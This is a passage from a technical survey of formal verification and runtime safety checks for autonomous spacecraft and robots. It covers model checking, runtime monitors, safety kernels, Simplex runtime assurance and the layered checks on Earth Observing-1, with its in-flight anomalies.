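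The cause was that the planner backed up from a dead end by undoing its most recent choice first. Suppose an early choice makes the goal impossible, and the planner then makes ten unrelated choices with three options each. It may try all 59,049 combinations of those ten before it reconsiders the early one.

The tests had missed this for several reasons. They were based on turns of at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. The team had also replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed the slack that had often let the planner fit everything in without backing up. Finally, the program that generated the tests did not use the model's structure, so it could miss failures like the one that depended on three durations at once.

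It was too late to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on the danger that a fault in flight might force the planner to restart at an awkward moment. They designed the two-day scenario to avoid constraint interactions they knew were harmful. Then they went through the model by hand and identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change. For example, a plan that starts just after a navigation window has closed cannot use that window. They wrote 88 test cases with start times at, near or between these 25 times, and the tests exposed two new bugs. The team concluded from the results that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of all possible start times, or about 14 minutes in two days, and they prepared a procedure in case it did.

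These 88 cases gave the team an estimate of how often the planner would fail, which the larger test suite had not. But the estimate depended on the engineers having found every boundary, and they had to do this by hand after the model and the code were frozen. Nayak and colleagues believed that a program could eventually do this analysis.

### Agents that act on beliefs

A planner produces a plan that engineers can examine before it is carried out. Belief-desire-intention agents are symbolic agents that instead choose their next action as events occur, using rules about what they believe and want. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe in *Verifying autonomous systems* how to check such an agent with AJPF, an extension of the model checker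 Java PathFinder.

The agent's program runs in an interpreter written in Java, so AJPF can execute the program itself and explore its possible runs without a separate model of the agent. The analyst only needs to replace the outside world with a list of everything the agent might perceive. Each time the agent checks for new information, AJPF tries every combination of items on the list.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a robot searching for an earthquake survivor on a grid of nine squares. With **B** for "the robot believes", one property they proved is:

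- □ (**B** can leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area empty))

The robot never believes that it may leave unless it believes that it has found the survivor or that nobody is there.

They also checked a program for satellites flying in formation, which its developers had already tested in simulation and on laboratory hardware. They found that it could not handle some rapid changes, such as a thruster reporting another fault just after the satellite had repaired it. The developers added rules for these cases. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues tested AJPF with a deliberate mistake. They stopped giving collision avoidance priority over following the route, so that their simulated aircraft would turn right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to navigate. AJPF caught the error when they checked the rule that an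 aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on.

Running the real program makes the search slow. When no thruster could fail, AJPF checked a satellite property in 10 seconds, searching 33 states. When any of three thrusters could fail, it took almost 80 minutes to search 16,609 states, between three and four per second. SPIN had searched the much larger model of the executive in only seconds. For a property about recovering from a broken thruster, Dennis and colleagues could let only one of the three fail, because the full version was too large.

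### When the beliefs are false

All these proofs are about the agent's decisions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster chose this limit deliberately, since nobody can model the real world exactly. They want to prove that an agent never chooses an action it believes will lead to harm, much as people judge a pilot by whether he made the safest choice given the available information. After an accident, this helps separate a bad decision from bad information, but it does not make the accident less likely if the information is bad. For example, if an aircraft's sensor never detects anything, its agent still satisfies the rule "if you believe another aircraft is approaching, turn right", because it never has that belief.

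The analyst has to add assumptions to prove anything about the world. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot will actually find the survivor, provided that its sensor detects a person exactly when the robot and the person are in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the survivor stays still. They state these conditions openly in the theorem, whereas in a model of the whole environment the conditions might be hidden in the details. Engineers must still establish by other means that the conditions hold.

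Webster and colleagues measured the effect of wrongly assuming that a sensor is perfect. They used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, on a simpler model of their aircraft. With a perfect sensor, the aircraft always obeyed the rule to turn right when another approached head-on. With a sensor that recognised 95% of such approaches, it obeyed the rule throughout a run only 87% of the time. This is probably lower than 95% because a run can include several encounters, and missing any one of them breaks the rule. The chance of detecting every encounter is about 90% with two and about 86% with three. For comparison, they cite a certification requirement that a single failure with potentially catastrophic results occur no more than once in a billion flying hours.

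## Runtime verification: checking the execution against a formula

Model checking requires a description of the program, the spacecraft or its surroundings in a form that a search can handle. Runtime verification does not need this description, because the monitor checks the events of the real program. It also avoids state explosion, because even a system with 10⁵⁰ possible states is in only one of them at a time.

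But the monitor checks only runs that happen, so it can miss the fault in the toy camera system as easily as a tester can. It can, however, check far more runs than a person. People had to interpret the results of the Remote Agent's planner tests, whereas a monitor can check a batch of tests overnight and keep working after launch.

### From a formula to a monitor

Suppose that whenever a heater is switched on, it must be switched off within ten ticks of the clock. If ◇≤10 means "at some point within the next ten ticks", the formula is:

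- □ (on → ◇≤10 off)

The monitor needs to store only one number, a deadline. When "on" arrives and there is no deadline, the monitor stores the current tick plus ten. When "off" arrives in time, the monitor erases the deadline. If the clock passes a stored deadline, the run has violated the formula. A repeated "on" does not change the deadline, because an "off" in time for the earlier "on" is also in time for the later one.

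| Tick | Event | Deadline afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | heater on | 13 | no violation so far |
| 7 | camera on | 13 | no violation so far |
| 9 | heater off | none | no violation so far |
| 20 | heater on | 30 | no violation so far |
| 26 | heater on | 30 | no violation so far |
| 31 | no event | 30 (missed) | violation |

The violation is final, and switching the heater off at tick 32 would not undo it.

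No event arrived at tick 31, so the monitor needed a clock to notice the missed deadline. A monitor that relies on event timestamps can't detect a missed deadline until the next event arrives. Kannan, Kim and colleagues point out in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* that if the program stops sending events, such a monitor never detects the violation. If the monitor has its own clock, engineers must allow for transmission delays and for differences between that clock and the program's.

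Software can build monitors from formulas automatically. One early tool that did so was Java PathExplorer, or JPaX, which Havelund and Rosu (2002), in *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer*, describe. Formulas about the past are the easiest to handle. Suppose a camera may take a picture only if it has been switched on and not switched off since. The monitor keeps one bit, *b*, and updates it at every event:

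- *b* now = (*b* before ∨ on) ∧ ¬off

If the camera takes a picture while *b* is false, the run has violated the formula. For a longer formula, the monitor evaluates each part, starting with the smallest. It needs only the current event and the values from the previous step, so its memory use and time per event depend on the length of the formula, not the length of the run.

For formulas about the future, JPaX could rewrite the formula after each event, so that it always stated what the rest of the run had to satisfy. Take the requirement that the spacecraft eventually takes every requested picture, □ (requested → ◇ taken). After a request, it becomes:

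- □ (requested → ◇ taken) ∧ ◇ taken

Once the spacecraft takes the picture, the part added to the formula disappears. In an earlier paper, Havelund and Rosu needed only eight rewriting rules to update formulas this way, and they noticed no difference in speed from a 1,400-line program that used a more elaborate method. But monitoring sometimes slowed the program being checked tenfold, and they suspected that much of the delay came from passing events between the parts of the tool.

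### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor sees only the part of a run that has already happened, which limits the verdicts it can give.

| Requirement | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera never takes a picture during thrust | no | yes |
| The heater always goes off within ten ticks | no | yes |
| The spacecraft eventually takes a picture | yes | no |
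| The spacecraft eventually takes every requested picture | no | no |
| The heater stays off for the first 100 ticks | yes | yes |

The requirement about every requested picture is the hardest to check. No finite trace can refute it, and none can confirm it, because the spacecraft may fail to meet the next request even if it has met every one so far.

A test has to end, though, and the tester wants a verdict when it does. JPaX treated a finished trace as if its last state continued forever, so an open request counted as a violation. This convention can also hide violations. For example, the formula ◇(□ heating ∨ □ ¬heating) requires the heater to eventually stay on or stay off. A thermostat that switches forever violates it, yet every finite trace passes because its last state is treated as permanent. Havelund and Rosu therefore advised caution with verdicts on such formulas. They trusted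 violations of safety properties because no later event can reverse those violations.

### Where the events come from

The heater formula uses the events "on" and "off", but a program contains variables and function calls, so someone has to define which changes in the program count as which events. The Monitoring and Checking project (MaC), which began at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997, made this definition a separate step. *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications* (Lee, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) separates the requirements from the description of the program. One script might define "on" as the moment a variable for heater power rises above zero. A second script states the requirement using only the word "on". If programmers rename the variable, they change only the first script.

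MaC also distinguished events, which happen at an instant, from conditions, which last. If the monitor receives no report of the event "heater switched on", it treats the event as not happening. If it receives no new report about the condition "heater is on", it treats the condition as unchanged. Treating a condition as unchanged is safe only if the program reports every change, so MaC used the scripts to work out where to insert reporting instructions. MaC could also call a recovery routine when it found a violation.

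Every monitor therefore needs a stream of discrete, correctly labelled events and a formula over them. Mistakes in either can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose the software reports "off" when it sends the command rather than when the current stops. If the relay sticks, the heater stays on but the monitor reports no violation. The monitor also cannot detect violations of a requirement that is missing from the formula.

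### Predicting errors that did not occur

For some programming errors, a single run contains evidence about other runs. JPaX used this to look for data races and deadlocks without a formula. It inserted instructions into the compiled Java program to report whenever a thread took or released a lock, or read or wrote a shared variable.

A data race occurs when two threads use the same variable at the same time and at least one of them is writing. Programmers usually prevent this by making every thread hold a particular lock while it uses the variable. JPaX used an existing algorithm, Eraser, to check whether such a lock existed. For each variable, Eraser keeps the set of locks that threads have held on every use so far. Suppose one thread writes to a variable while holding locks 1 and 2, so the set is {1, 2}. Another thread writes to it while holding only lock 2, which reduces the set to {2}.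 A third thread then writes while holding only lock 1, and the set becomes empty. No single lock protects the variable, so the second and third threads could write at the same time in another run, even if their writes were minutes apart in this one. To avoid needless warnings, Eraser does not warn while only one thread has used the variable, or while other threads only read it after one thread has set it up.

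To detect possible deadlocks, JPaX built a graph of the order in which threads took locks. If a thread holding lock 1 takes lock 2, the graph gets an arrow from 1 to 2. If another thread takes them in the opposite order, the arrows form a loop. The two threads may have run at different times without trouble, but if each took its first lock at the same moment, each would wait forever for the other. A loop can be harmless, for instance when both threads must first take a third lock, so that they can't take the other two at the same time. JPaX gave no warning in that case.

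Applying both race analysis and lock-order analysis to the same program can be useful, because fixing one kind of error may cause the other. Havelund's *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs* gives a small example in which two threads read each other's data. Adding a lock removes the race but creates a possible deadlock, which the lock-order analysis then reports.

Havelund also tried the method on a small Java model of the Remote Agent's failure in flight. To make the problem harder, he added 40 unrelated threads, which gave the program more than 10¹⁶⁰ states. The race analysis detected that the planner read the event counter without a lock. A model checker then searched only the planner and executive threads and found the deadlock. The whole process took 25 seconds. The result is encouraging, but Havelund already knew the error and had written the model around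 it. The lock-order analysis alone would probably have missed the deadlock, because the two tasks were waiting for signals, not for each other's locks.

If the program never reaches the faulty code during a run, the trace still holds no evidence about it. Later tools were designed mainly to extract more information from each trace. Daian, Guth and colleagues (2016) say their tool, RV-Predict, reports only real races and finds every race that any equally reliable tool could find from the same trace.

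### The K9 rover comparison

*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (2004) describes a controlled experiment in which Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues at NASA Ames compared these methods on the executive of K9, a prototype Mars rover. They put twelve old bugs from the program's revision history back into the code. They used one for training, and another turned out to be unreachable, which left ten.

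The original executive had about 35,000 lines of C++. Because the tools could not process C++, the researchers translated its core into 7,300 lines of Java and, for static analysis, 4,500 lines of C. Four two-person teams each used a different method: ordinary testing, static analysis, model checking with Java PathFinder, or runtime analysis. The runtime team had JPaX and DBRover, a monitor for formulas with time limits. Each team spent 16 hours on each of three successive versions of the program.

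| Seeded bug | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | found | found | found |
| Subtler deadlock | missed | found | found |
| Deadlock over waiting and signalling | missed | missed | found |
| Data race, present in all three versions | missed | found in every version | found only in the last version |
| Errors in carrying out plans | missed two caused by malformed plans | best result | better than testing |

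JPaX found the race and every deadlock that involved a loop of locks, with no false alarms. It was not designed to find the deadlock involving waiting and signalling, which resembles the Remote Agent's failure in flight. Model checking found that deadlock but took more effort. The model-checking team began with an abstraction that let time behave arbitrarily, spent hours on a false alarm, and then switched to a more realistic abstraction that could miss errors. False alarms became rarer with each version as the team improved its abstraction and got to know the code.

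Formula monitoring was less successful than lock analysis. One test plan required a second drive to start within ten seconds of the end of the first:

- □ (first drive ends → ◇≤10 second drive starts)

This has the same form as the heater formula, but the team had to write new formulas for each plan and insert reporting code by hand. For short plans, reading the program's output was usually quicker, though the monitor caught some errors that the team had missed in the output. The researchers later built a framework in which a model checker generates every plan up to a chosen size, together with the formulas that each plan should satisfy, and a monitor checks the resulting runs. This addresses the work of writing formulas and part of the coverage problem, since the testers had missed the two malformed-plan bugs by not trying enough combinations.

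The static-analysis team looked for different errors in different code, so its results are not comparable. Static analysis examines source code without running it. Each run of the tool typically took eight hours and marked so many operations as possibly faulty that the team overlooked some obvious errors. But while sorting through the warnings, the team read the code closely enough to find four errors that nobody had planted and that the tool was not designed to catch.

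The experiment supports using lock analysis early, because it was accurate and took little effort. It is weaker evidence for ranking the methods overall, because only two people used each method and several of the researchers had built the tools under test. Developers had already found all the bugs by ordinary means, which should have favored testing, yet testing still did worst. The teams also reported 18 apparently new bugs, which the researchers left out because they could not tell whether the bugs were all distinct. Model checking found only two of these, so including them would have improved the standing of testing and runtime analysis.

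### Monitors for flight software and robots

JPaX was a tool for testing Java programs on ordinary computers. Later monitors had to run on flight computers, which have less memory and strict time limits. Copilot, a language for writing monitors that NASA has supported since about 2010, compiles each monitor into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. The monitor reads the flight program's variables at regular intervals, so engineers do not have to insert a reporting instruction wherever a variable changes, but it can miss a change that is reversed before the next reading. NASA was still releasing new versions of Copilot in 2025, and a companion tool, Ogma, packages Copilot monitors for robots and spacecraft.

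R2U2, which began at NASA Ames, can run on a separate programmable chip, where it reads the signals passing between components without altering the flight software or taking processor time from it. Its formulas put time limits on "always" and "eventually", so every requirement gets a definite verdict after a known delay.

Researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory took a simpler approach for the Curiosity rover and checked the logs of ground tests after each run. Their tool, LogScope, could check, for example, that a success report followed every command, with no failure report in between. The flight software already wrote these logs, so checking them did not slow it down. Checking afterwards cannot stop a fault in progress, but that matters little during testing.

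Robots are another ready source of events. Many run on middleware such as ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels. A monitor can read the messages on those channels without changing the programs. ROSMonitoring, a tool that does this, can also block messages that violate the specification before they reach the receiver. It cannot observe what happens inside a program.

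According to *Decisional Architectures*, from the French robotics laboratory LAAS, programmers there describe each robot component in a specification language called GenoM. Tools then use this description to generate both the component's code and a matching formal model. Engineers can run a model checker on the model before operation. During operation, an engine called Hippo executes the same model to check the robot's behaviour and enforce its properties. In one experiment, Hippo ran on a drone's own computer and controlled the drone at 10,000 steps per second. LAAS still lists the systematic use of such monitors on robots as a future challenge.

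## Safety kernels and layered command checks

A passive monitor reports a violation after it has happened. If a wrong command could ruin an instrument, engineers want to stop it before it reaches the hardware. They can pass every command through a safety kernel, a small trusted component that blocks unsafe ones. They then have to verify only the kernel, not the much larger planner and executive above it.

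### Rushby's two conditions

The idea comes from computer security. In 1972, an expert panel proposed protecting secret data with a single mechanism that handles every attempt to read or write it. The mechanism has to be correct, impossible to bypass and safe from tampering. Designers of such a security kernel assume that an adversary wrote all the other software to defeat the kernel.

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could prevent accidents. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives his answer as a formula. Let P be a statement that must always be true, such as "the two crossing roads never both have a green light". Let op\* be the set of all sequences of operations that any part of the software could carry out. To show that a kernel maintains P, engineers generally have to prove:

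- ∀α ∈ op\*: P(α)

In words, P holds after every sequence of operations α, whether the operations come from inside or outside the kernel. The sequences include everything a faulty planner might send, so the proof needs no assumptions about the planner.

A kernel can give this guarantee only if P refers solely to variables that the kernel controls and nothing outside the kernel can make P false.

### A worked example

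Suppose a spacecraft's camera cover must be closed whenever the spacecraft turns, because a turn could sweep the open camera past the Sun. Here, P is ¬(cover open ∧ turning). The kernel handles four commands:

- Open the cover: accept only if the spacecraft is not turning.
- Close the cover: always accept.
- Start a turn: accept only if the cover is closed.
- Stop the turn: always accept.

The spacecraft starts with the cover closed and no turn in progress, so P is true. Closing the cover or stopping a turn can't make P false. Opening the cover would do so only during a turn, and starting a turn would do so only with the cover open, and the kernel rejects both. If P is true before a command, it is therefore true afterwards, and by induction it stays true after any number of commands. Checking four commands has covered infinitely many sequences, including this one from a badly confused planner:

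| Command | Kernel's response | Cover afterwards | Turning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a turn | accept | closed | yes |
| Open the cover | reject | closed | yes |
| Stop the turn | accept | closed | no |
| Open the cover | accept | open | no |
| Start a turn | reject | open | no |
| Close the cover | accept | closed | no |
| Start a turn | accept | closed | yes |

The proof assumes that the kernel checks and carries out each command in one indivisible step. Otherwise, "open the cover" and "start a turn" could both pass their checks before either is carried out, which is the same flaw that broke the toy camera lock.

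Both conditions can fail in practice. If "closed" only means that the kernel has sent the command to close, a jammed motor can leave the cover open while the kernel's record shows it as closed. The kernel should read a sensor and treat the cover as open until the sensor shows otherwise, though it then depends on the sensor. And if another program can command a turn directly, or a leaking thruster can start one, P can become false without the kernel handling any command.

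### What a kernel cannot guarantee

Rushby concluded that kernels can rigorously exclude certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, but not faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should. A kernel can only block commands from the software above it. If it rejected every command, P would stay true forever and the spacecraft would never take a picture. In temporal logic, a kernel can enforce a safety property such as □ ¬(open ∧ turning), but not a liveness property such as □ (requested → ◇ taken).

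Refusing a command can also be dangerous. Suppose the cover jams open while the camera is drifting towards the Sun. The kernel in the example would block every turn, including the one that would save the camera. The kernel would be working correctly, but its rule would be wrong because it forbids turning with the cover open, when the danger is pointing the open camera at the Sun.

Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, examined how many real safety rules suit a kernel, using two systems at the University of Virginia. They identified 42 safety rules for an experimental brain surgery device, which used electromagnets to steer a small magnet through the patient's brain, and 43 for a research reactor.

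Some of these rules only restrict commands. The current requested for an electromagnet must lie between −100 and +100 amperes, and an X-ray source must have been off for 0.2 seconds before it switches on again. Other rules require an action. If the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second, the currents must drop to zero. The reactor's control system must adjust the position of a regulating rod at least once a second. A kernel can't make the control software calculate the right adjustment, but it could detect that no adjustment had arrived and shut the reactor down, since shutdown is a safe state for a reactor.

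Knight and Wika sorted the rules into twelve classes, which fitted both systems well. For a prototype kernel, they chose the six classes closest to the operation of the devices, because the devices cause the harm. Enforcing the rest would have made the kernel more expensive and harder to check. The similarity between the two sets of rules suggested that one design could serve many applications. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight (1994) describe a translator that generates a kernel from a list of parameters, and warn that a kernel will usually have to run alongside a large amount of unreliable software. In the 1995 dissertation *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, Wika concluded that a kernel could enforce a significant set of rules about devices, despite certain component failures. This shows that the approach is feasible, but both case studies came from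 the same project, and neither measured how many accidents a kernel would prevent.

The kernel's position also affects which faults it can catch. Traffic lights already had a separate hardware unit that checked the controller's outputs. It required a delay of at least 2.6 seconds before a conflicting light could turn green, a low figure because it had to suit every junction. In Ammann's example, an engineer decides that one junction needs 6 seconds. The hardware unit would accept a delay of 5 seconds there, but a kernel inside the controller, set to the local figure, would reject it. However, only the hardware unit would detect a short circuit that lit two conflicting greens, because no command would have caused it. Ammann therefore recommended using both.

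### Checking a robot's requests

Researchers at LAAS put a command checker called the Requests and Replies Checker (R2C) between the decision-making and functional levels of their robots. The functional level was a set of modules that each did one job, such as driving the wheels or reading the laser scanner. Ingrand explains in *LAAS architecture* that every request to the modules and every report back passed through R2C, so it could keep a running record of what they were doing. An operator gave R2C a formal model of permitted and forbidden states. If a request would have led to a forbidden state, R2C rejected it or stopped one of the activities already running.

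Even a sensible request can arrive at the wrong moment, because the decision-making level works more slowly than the modules and with a simplified picture of the robot. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, identify five kinds of rule for such cases:

| Rule for activities X and Y | How the software can enforce it |
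|---|---|
| X may start only if a condition is true | reject X, or make the condition true first |
| X may not start while Y is running | reject X |
| X may not continue after a request for Y | interrupt X |
| Y has priority over X | reject X while Y is running, and interrupt X when a request for Y arrives |
| X and Y may never run together | reject the newer request, or interrupt the older activity |

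For example, a satellite may fire its thrusters only if its camera lens is protected. The software could also hold a request until it became safe, but Powell and colleagues considered the delays impractical for real-time control.

One experiment tested whether software enforces such rules by randomly altering a valid series of requests to Dala, a robot set up as a planetary rover, so that some requests came at the wrong time. A separate program then checked the log for missed blocks, in which the software allowed a dangerous activity, and false blocks, in which it stopped a harmless one.

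R2C controlled the requests to the modules but not what happened inside them, and its record of the robot's state could differ from theirs. *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, by Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues, describes how they replaced R2C on Dala using BIP (for behaviour, interaction and priority), a framework from the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble.

A BIP program consists of many small state machines. Rules called connectors specify which of the machines' steps may happen together and under what conditions, and priorities decide between steps when several are possible. An engine runs the model directly by working out which steps the rules allow, picking one, running the ordinary code attached to it, and repeating. R2C had to catch a forbidden request on its way to the modules, whereas the BIP engine never selects a forbidden step.

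*A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robots in Human Environments* gives several of Dala's rules. The robot may not take high-resolution pictures while moving, because they would blur. The navigation module may not start driving to a target until it has received its settings and a speed. The robot must stop if the latest speed instruction is more than ten ticks (about a tenth of a second) old. This last rule protects against an omission, because it takes effect when the navigation module stops sending speed instructions. To prevent a race between two modules, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues used a single token, which a module had to hold while handling a request.

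Every rule removes some possible steps, and together the rules might leave none, which would be a deadlock. The team checked the model for deadlocks with a tool called D-Finder. Listing every reachable state would have taken too long, so D-Finder instead calculates conditions that all reachable states must meet, then looks for deadlocked states that also meet them. If it finds none, the model cannot deadlock. Any it finds may be false alarms, because some states that meet the conditions are unreachable. In the first experiment, which covered the four modules Dala needed to navigate by laser, every suspected deadlock was unreachable.

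Later work found a real deadlock in the navigation module, where three timers had to tick together. One timer could not tick until the module's message handler was free. The handler was waiting to start the "stop" service, which could not begin until two earlier activities had finished, and those activities needed the next tick to continue. The module therefore could not carry out a request to stop. The researchers fixed this by letting the timers inside the module continue without the one waiting for the handler.

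BIP guarantees the order and timing of activities, but not that the code inside them produces correct results. If the laser module fails to detect a wall, the robot can hit the wall without breaking any rule. LAAS has continued this line of work. *ProSkill* (Ingrand, 2024), for example, extends formal modelling upwards to the skills that a robot uses to carry out a plan.

### Simplex: replacing a command instead of blocking it

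Blocking a command is safe only if the system can safely go without it. A slow robot can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft in flight cannot. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed an architecture called Simplex for systems that need continuous control. They originally designed it to let engineers upgrade a running system's controller without having to trust the new version.

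Simplex pairs a complex controller that performs well but is untrusted with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A small trusted program, the decision module, normally passes on the untrusted controller's commands, but switches to the backup before the system leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep it safe.

This region is smaller than the set of safe states. Suppose a robot is driving towards a ledge at 2 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from speed *v* at a braking rate *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which is 2 metres here. If the robot is 1 metre from the ledge, it is still in a safe state, but the backup controller cannot stop it before it goes over.

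The decision module also has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second, and the untrusted controller might accelerate the robot at 1 metre per second squared between checks. The robot would travel 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second, and would then need another 2.205 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the backup if the ledge is less than 2.41 metres away.

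For systems with more variables, engineers often describe the recoverable region with a Lyapunov function, a formula that assigns each state a number, roughly its distance from a stable resting state. They choose the formula so that the number never rises while the backup is in control. If every state with a number below some limit is safe, the backup will keep the system safe when starting from any of those states. The decision module then only has to calculate one number and compare it with the limit, however complex the untrusted controller is.

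In Rushby's terms, P is now "the system is in the recoverable region". But P refers to physical quantities such as position and speed, which the decision module can control only to the extent that its model of the physics is right. On a wet floor that halved the braking rate, the robot would need 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and a switch at 2.41 metres would come too late. Engineers now call such arrangements runtime assurance, and have since used neural networks as the untrusted controller.

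### Four levels of protection on Earth Observing-1

The most thorough use of layered checks on a symbolic agent in space was on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite. It carried the Autonomous Sciencecraft, an agent that searched the satellite's images for events such as eruptions and floods and changed its own plan to photograph them again. *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, describes the agent's design and what went wrong in flight.

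The agent's planner, CASPER, scheduled activities over periods of tens of minutes or more. The agent's executive, SCL, turned these activities into commands and reacted within seconds. SCL checked the satellite's state before sending each command, confirmed that the flight software had received it, and later checked that it had the expected effect. The conventional flight software applied its own checks and rejected dangerous commands from any source, including people on the ground. Operators could also cut off the agent's commands or shut it down, just as a single command could switch off the Remote Agent. As a further precaution, the agent ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the satellite's main computer, according to NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*.

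To decide what to check, experts on each part of the satellite listed the ways the agent could damage the satellite. For each hazard, the team looked for a safeguard at all four levels (ground operations, planner, executive and flight software) and built every one that took reasonable effort. One hazard was overheating. The Hyperion camera could stay on for no more than 19 minutes, and the other main camera for no more than 60.

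| Level | Protection against overheating |
|---|---|
| Ground operations | Check that an "off" command follows every "on" command within the time limit |
| Planner | Schedule "on" and "off" together, as parts of one activity, within the limit |
| Executive | Time how long the instrument has been on, and switch it off if it reaches the limit |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if it stays on too long |

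These safeguards cover different failures. The executive's timer switches the camera off if the planner leaves out the "off" command or the command gets lost. If the whole agent crashes, the flight software keeps running on another processor.

A wrong limit is harder to catch. If the camera could really survive only 15 minutes, every check that used the 19-minute figure would fail together. The flight software had one check that did not depend on this figure. It measured Hyperion's temperature and started a shutdown if the temperature rose too high. The team still did not want to rely on this last level. Tran and colleagues say that fault protection is not foolproof and that the agent should never put the satellite in danger in the first place.

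The levels also helped with testing. The team used the executive's rules to check the planner's output and a simulator to check the executive's. They could not test every case, because the satellite's state and the observation goals together had 38 parameters. Even two values for each would have given 2³⁸ combinations, or about 270 billion. The simulator also could not reveal a wrong assumption about the satellite if it contained the same mistake.

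### Four anomalies in flight

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail.

| Date | Cause | What the agent did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | A timing bug in the flight software made a successful data-preparation step look like a failure | The executive blocked one image analysis and the planner cancelled another | Proposed: check more than one status record |
| 15 July 2004 | The executive's model required the transceiver to show the right voltage and current before it was on | The executive blocked a planned download, then refused to erase the recorder | Removed the constraint |
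| 31 January 2005 | Operators switched on the transceiver by hand for an unscheduled contact | The planner found a conflict and deleted the next contact | Removed the constraint |
| 26 February 2005 | A busy processor delayed the news that a camera cover had closed | The executive sent the command to close the cover again | Proposed: check more than one sensor reading |

The April case shows how the planner and the executive worked together. The agent had photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and was due to analyse the image immediately and again an hour later. When the preparation step was reported to have failed, the planner had already committed to the first analysis and could not withdraw it, so the executive blocked it. The planner still had time to remove the second. The preparation had in fact succeeded, so both cancelled analyses would have been harmless. The layers still worked as designed,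 and Tran and colleagues present the case as evidence that they kept the agent safe.

In July, the error was in the model, which required the transceiver's voltage and current readings to be correct before the transceiver was on, when those readings meant nothing. Testing had missed this because the testbed had no transceiver, and the simulator always supplied the readings of one that was already on. Operators had to start the download themselves. The executive was supposed to erase the images after the download, but another check prevented this because the download had not taken place. Without that check, the satellite could have lost images that nobody had received.

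The January anomaly began when operators turned the transceiver on by hand, an action that the planner's model did not allow for. The model let the transceiver go only from off to on or from on to off, so the next planned contact, which would turn on a transceiver that was already on, caused a conflict. The planner deleted the contact. The operators removed the conflict by switching the transceiver off at the end of their session, but by then the planner rated restoring the contact so close to its start time as too risky. A planner that waited longer before resolving conflicts might have kept the contact, and the developers had begun experimenting with this.

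The February anomaly was the mildest. The cover had closed at the first command, and closing it again did no harm.

Tran and colleagues say that incorrect models of the satellite were the most common cause of the agent's anomalies overall. They blame the lack of a realistic testbed, which forced them to use simulators with several wrong assumptions. Of these four cases, only July's is clearly a modelling error, although January's also involved a model that left out something operators could do. The satellite's diagnosis engine, Livingstone, was not running during any of the four, and it would not have detected errors in the planner or executive because its model covered only the satellite.

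None of the anomalies endangered the satellite. According to NASA JPL, the agent had been the satellite's main operations system since November 2004, and by August 2005 it had made more than 3,000 further observations after completing its formal trials. This is a good record, but the four cases are weak evidence of how well the checks would have stopped a dangerous command, because the agent did not send one. In three of the four, the agent blocked or cancelled something legitimate. Only the refusal to erase the recorder clearly prevented a loss.

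False blocks put pressure on engineers to relax the rules. Both repairs the team made removed a constraint involving the transceiver. The team decided that the January change posed no risk to the satellite, though Tran and colleagues call the solution "not ideal". In July, the team removed the voltage check. It could perhaps have moved the check to just after the transceiver came on, when the readings would have been meaningful. Removing the check was simpler and restored the downloads, but it also meant that the executive would no longer detect a real voltage problem.

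## How far missions, research groups and regulators adopted the methods

Engineers on Earth Observing-1 relied mainly on layered checks, safety reviews and tests, and teams on other autonomous spacecraft mostly did the same. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) examines seven pieces of flight software and concludes that testing and informal methods, such as code and design reviews, took most of the effort for each one. Chien works at JPL and helped build the Earth Observing-1 agent.

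| Flight software | Task | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Controlled Deep Space 1 for about two days in 1999 | Model checking of part of the executive |
| Autonomous Sciencecraft | Ran Earth Observing-1 until 2017 | Static analysis; executive checks generated from the planner's model |
| WATCH | Analysed images on the Mars Exploration Rovers | Static analysis |
| AEGIS | Picks targets for instruments on Mars rovers | Static analysis |
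| Curiosity's flight software | Runs the whole rover | Model checking of critical concurrent code; code generated from state diagrams; static analysis |
| IPEX | Planned observations and analysed images on a small satellite | Static analysis |
| Perseverance's onboard planner | Schedules most of the rover's activities | Static analysis |

Chien counts static analysis as a formal method, and four of the seven cases used no other formal method. The planner for Perseverance has about 56,000 lines of code, and its developers tested it on scenarios from roughly a year of the rover's operations. As of spring 2022, they aimed to start using it in 2023.

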